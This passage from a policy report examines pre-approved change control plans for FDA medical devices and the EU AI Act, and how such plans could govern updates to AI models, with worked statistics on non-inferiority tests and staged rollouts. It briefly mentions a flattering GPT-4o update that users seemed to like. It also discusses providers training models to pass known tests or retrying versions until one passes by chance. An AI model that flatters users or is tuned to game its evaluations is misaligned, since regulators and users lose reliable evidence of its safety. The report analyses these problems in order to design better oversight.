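| Modification protocol | Where new data will come from, how retraining will work, which tests a new version must pass, and how users will get the update |
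| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect |

The maker has to keep its test cases separate from the training data, and the test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker should also compare each new version with both the original and the previous version, to catch small losses in performance that add up over several updates.

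A plan can cover retraining on more data from the same kind of patient, new equipment that meets a stated standard, or better performance for a group of patients the device already serves. It cannot change what the device is for. The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's standard | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
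| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the maker judges the results against a different standard from the one in the plan |

In the ventilator example, the maker lost the exemption because it could not follow the agreed method, even though the plan allowed the change it made. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application.

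The label should tell users that the device has a plan for changes and that updates may alter its performance. After an update, the maker should revise the label to describe what changed, how well the device now works and what data the maker used. A new version may also need a new device identifier. A hospital that keeps good records should therefore be able to match a harm to the version in use at the time.

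### A patient monitor, from retraining to release

One of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the original version detects 90% of unstable episodes. Under the plan, the maker can release a new version if it clearly reduces false alarms and its detection rate is no more than three percentage points below the original's, a limit called the non-inferiority margin.

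The maker collects new recordings, retrains the model and tests both versions on 1,000 set-aside episodes. The original detects 900 and the new version 895, with 30 detected only by the original and 25 only by the new version. The new version's detection rate is half a percentage point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 points lower to 1.0 point higher. The whole interval is inside the margin, and false alarms fall by a quarter. The maker revises the label, tells hospitals, files its records and releases the update without sending the FDA an application.

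Suppose the maker had tested only 200 episodes. The original detects 180, the new version detects 179, and they disagree on 11. The loss is still half a point, but the confidence interval now extends to a loss of 3.8 points, so the new version fails. It may be just as good, but the maker has not collected enough evidence to show it.

After a failed test, the maker must record the failure and hold back the change, but Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change* that this applies only to an "unresolvable" failure. If an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, the maker can repeat the test. That is reasonable if the cause was a loose cable, for example, but the maker does the investigating and has an incentive to find an unrelated cause.

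The FDA also considers a case where the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. The maker would need a new application before advertising this useful ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A device maker can treat an unexpected ability as an exception, but new abilities are often the reason a developer releases a general-purpose model.

### Few plans and little evidence of results

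*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans publicly disclosed all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Where makers described how they would notify users, 70% would change the label or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily miss, and only 30% would contact users directly.

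The researchers could not identify what was holding makers back. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a plan takes a lot of work upfront and may not save time later. Another likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes as a particular problem for innovative AI devices.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or stated how much drift would lead the maker to retrain. The FDA may have seen more detail, since makers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries. But outsiders cannot use the summaries to check whether a maker is responding to drift as it promised.

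These studies counted plans but did not measure whether patients benefited. One maker, Imvaria, has published results for an update to Fibresolve, software that examines chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The second version added another AI model and used the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on data from the same 300 patients.

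| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan had set a margin of ten percentage points, and version 2 passed easily. The confidence interval for the change in the first row runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and these totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. This is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but weak evidence that it is better.

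Ten points is a generous margin for a device that finds 41% of cases, because a version ten points worse would miss about a quarter of the patients the original found. The patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test provides little information about today's patients and scanners. Using the same patients for both versions made the comparison more precise, but a maker that reused them for every update could gradually fit its software to those 300 people. Some of the researchers worked for Imvaria.

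The update nevertheless shows how much a plan can allow. Imvaria added a new model and three new inputs without a new application. The plan could cover such a large change because the device's purpose and test stayed the same.

### The European version

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption. A high-risk AI system, which can include a medical device, needs a new conformity assessment (a formal check against the legal requirements) whenever someone substantially modifies it. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed this documentation must be. The exemption could therefore cover almost any update if the description is vague, or almost none if it is very precise.

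Under the Act's original timetable, the rule applies to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028. A separate proposal would add change control plans to the EU's law on medical devices.

### From one task to any task

The patient monitor performs one task, and experts can judge whether each alarm was correct. A general-purpose model writes code, gives health advice and comforts lonely people, and an update can improve one of these abilities and weaken another. Current plans were not meant for such products. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement". But AI providers replace whole models every few months and often discover what a new model can do only after training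 it.

A plan is more practical for a product with a narrow purpose. The maker of the coding assistant could ask a regulator to approve in advance any new snapshot that fixed nearly as many of the 1,000 old bugs as the original did, introduced no more security holes and never touched files outside the project. The plan would not cover new tools, so the web browser would need a separate review.

For a general-purpose model, the regulator could set limits on harm and leave usefulness to the provider. For example, each new version would have to refuse dangerous requests about as reliably as the original and flatter users no more than the original did. The provider could change anything those limits don't cover.

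But each added limit raises the chance of a false alarm. If a plan had 50 independent tests and each wrongly failed a harmless update 5% of the time, 92% of harmless updates would fail at least one. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% per test would lower that to about 5%, but each test would then need many more questions to detect a real decline. A regulator would do better with a few limits on serious harms than with a long list.

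### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose a system designed for models that providers run on their own servers. It replaces vague terms such as "material change", on which rules like the EU code's Measure 7.6 depend, with three triggers. Each has its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Carry out a full new evaluation |
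| Drift | Behaviour on a large, fixed set of prompts moves beyond a threshold | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the hardest to avoid because it does not depend on anyone's expectations or test results. In the Claude Code episode of 2026, it would have covered the lower reasoning effort in March and the new prompt instruction in April. Customers could have compared the dates of these changes with their own complaints. The trigger might have missed the deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, because session memory is not on the list. The prompt instruction lasted only four days, so with a 30-day reporting deadline Anthropic could have removed it before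 having to disclose it.

Requiring only disclosure is not enough when a provider adds a new tool. The coding assistant's provider could add the browser, log the change and release it without testing what the assistant does online, unless the capability tests happened to include web pages. A regulator could fix this by requiring tests whenever a change gives a system new permissions, such as to use the internet, access a bank account or delete files.

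The drift trigger needs a threshold, and the ones Abraham and Bucknall give are only illustrations. A regulator could measure drift by the share of outcomes that change between versions, minus the share expected to change by chance, but people would still have to read a sample of the answers to tell whether the advice had got worse.

The proposal mainly covers what a provider must do after a change. It would become a form of advance approval if a regulator agreed on tests and thresholds with each provider beforehand and let the provider release any version that met them.

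### Gates on the customer's side

Companies that use a hosted model can write their own plans for updates without waiting for a regulator. Chishti and colleagues propose that such a company write down what the model must do, group its tests by type of risk, and adopt an update only if every group passes. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time, and introduce no security violations. Testing each group separately prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another.

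Chishti and colleagues admit that they set their thresholds by intuition. A model that passes 96% of database tests in the long run would still, by chance, miss the 95% requirement on a fresh set of 100 tests more than a third of the time. A model that garbles one data file in a hundred would pass all 100 formatting tests about as often. Companies therefore need to repeat their tests, which costs money, and the researchers leave open how many repetitions are enough.

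A gate also works only if the customer can refuse the update. The customer therefore has to request a fixed snapshot of the model instead of an alias, which can switch to a newer version, and finish testing the new snapshot before the provider retires the old one. The provider also has to tell customers about changes to filters and routing, or they will not know when to test.

### Releasing to a few users first

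A provider can also give a new version to a small, random share of users and compare them with users still on the old one before widening the release. This can reveal problems that nobody wrote a test for, because real users make requests that testers did not anticipate.

Suppose one user in 1,000 normally complains each week, and a new version raises the rate to 1.1 in 1,000. If a service with 500 million weekly users gave the new version to 1% of them, it would expect about 5,500 complaints from those five million people, compared with 5,000 from an equal group on the old version. Chance would usually account for a difference of only about 100, so the increase would be obvious within a week. A firm with 100,000 users would have only 1,000 in its test group and would expect about one complaint from either version, too few to reveal the increase.

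Testing an update on many users does not help if the provider measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. A plan approved in advance could require the provider to name the test results that would stop a release, and a regulator could insist that these include signs of harm as well as signs that users dislike the update.

A week-long trial would also miss a harm that takes months to develop. Providers could keep some users on the old version for longer, but if they change something every week, many trials will overlap. In 2026, two unrelated experiments helped to hide a bug from Anthropic's own staff. These trials also differ ethically from drug trials, because patients agree to take part, while chatbot users may not know they have been given a test version. This hardly matters for a minor change in style, but the provider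 should test a change that affects advice about suicide much more thoroughly before involving the public.

### Gaming, blind spots and self-checking

A company that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. It can also keep testing new versions until one passes by luck. If it makes 20 versions that are all slightly too risky, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the company can release that one. The FDA's requirement to record failures helps because an inspector can see how many attempts came before the success. A regulator could also limit the number of attempts.

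Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Tests are difficult to keep secret with a hosted model because the provider's servers receive every question. The regulator would need a steady supply of new questions or an agreement that the provider would not keep the questions it receives. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, since many providers' terms could be used against them.

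No list of tests covers everything. Before Eprex, a comparability protocol would probably have specified the same chemical comparisons and volunteer studies the maker carried out, and the new version would have passed. A plan therefore needs a way to respond to unexpected harm. The FDA asks device makers how they will track harm after each update and whether they can return to an earlier version. For AI models, a regulator could also respond to a serious harm by suspending the provider's permission to use its plan until it added a test for that harm. This would not help the first victims, but it would stop later updates with the same problem from passing.

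The objection that makers check their own work applies to drugs too, since drug companies run most of their own tests. The FDA can inspect their factories and records, and companies that lie face penalties. An AI regulator would need similar access. Without it, outsiders cannot confirm that the model a provider tested is the one it serves.

Inspectors would not have to repeat every test. Suppose they checked one weekly update in ten, chosen at random, and always detected a false result when they looked. A company that cheated every week would have a 99.6% chance of being caught within a year, but one that cheated only once would have a 10% chance. To deter a single cheat, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the company's expected gain.
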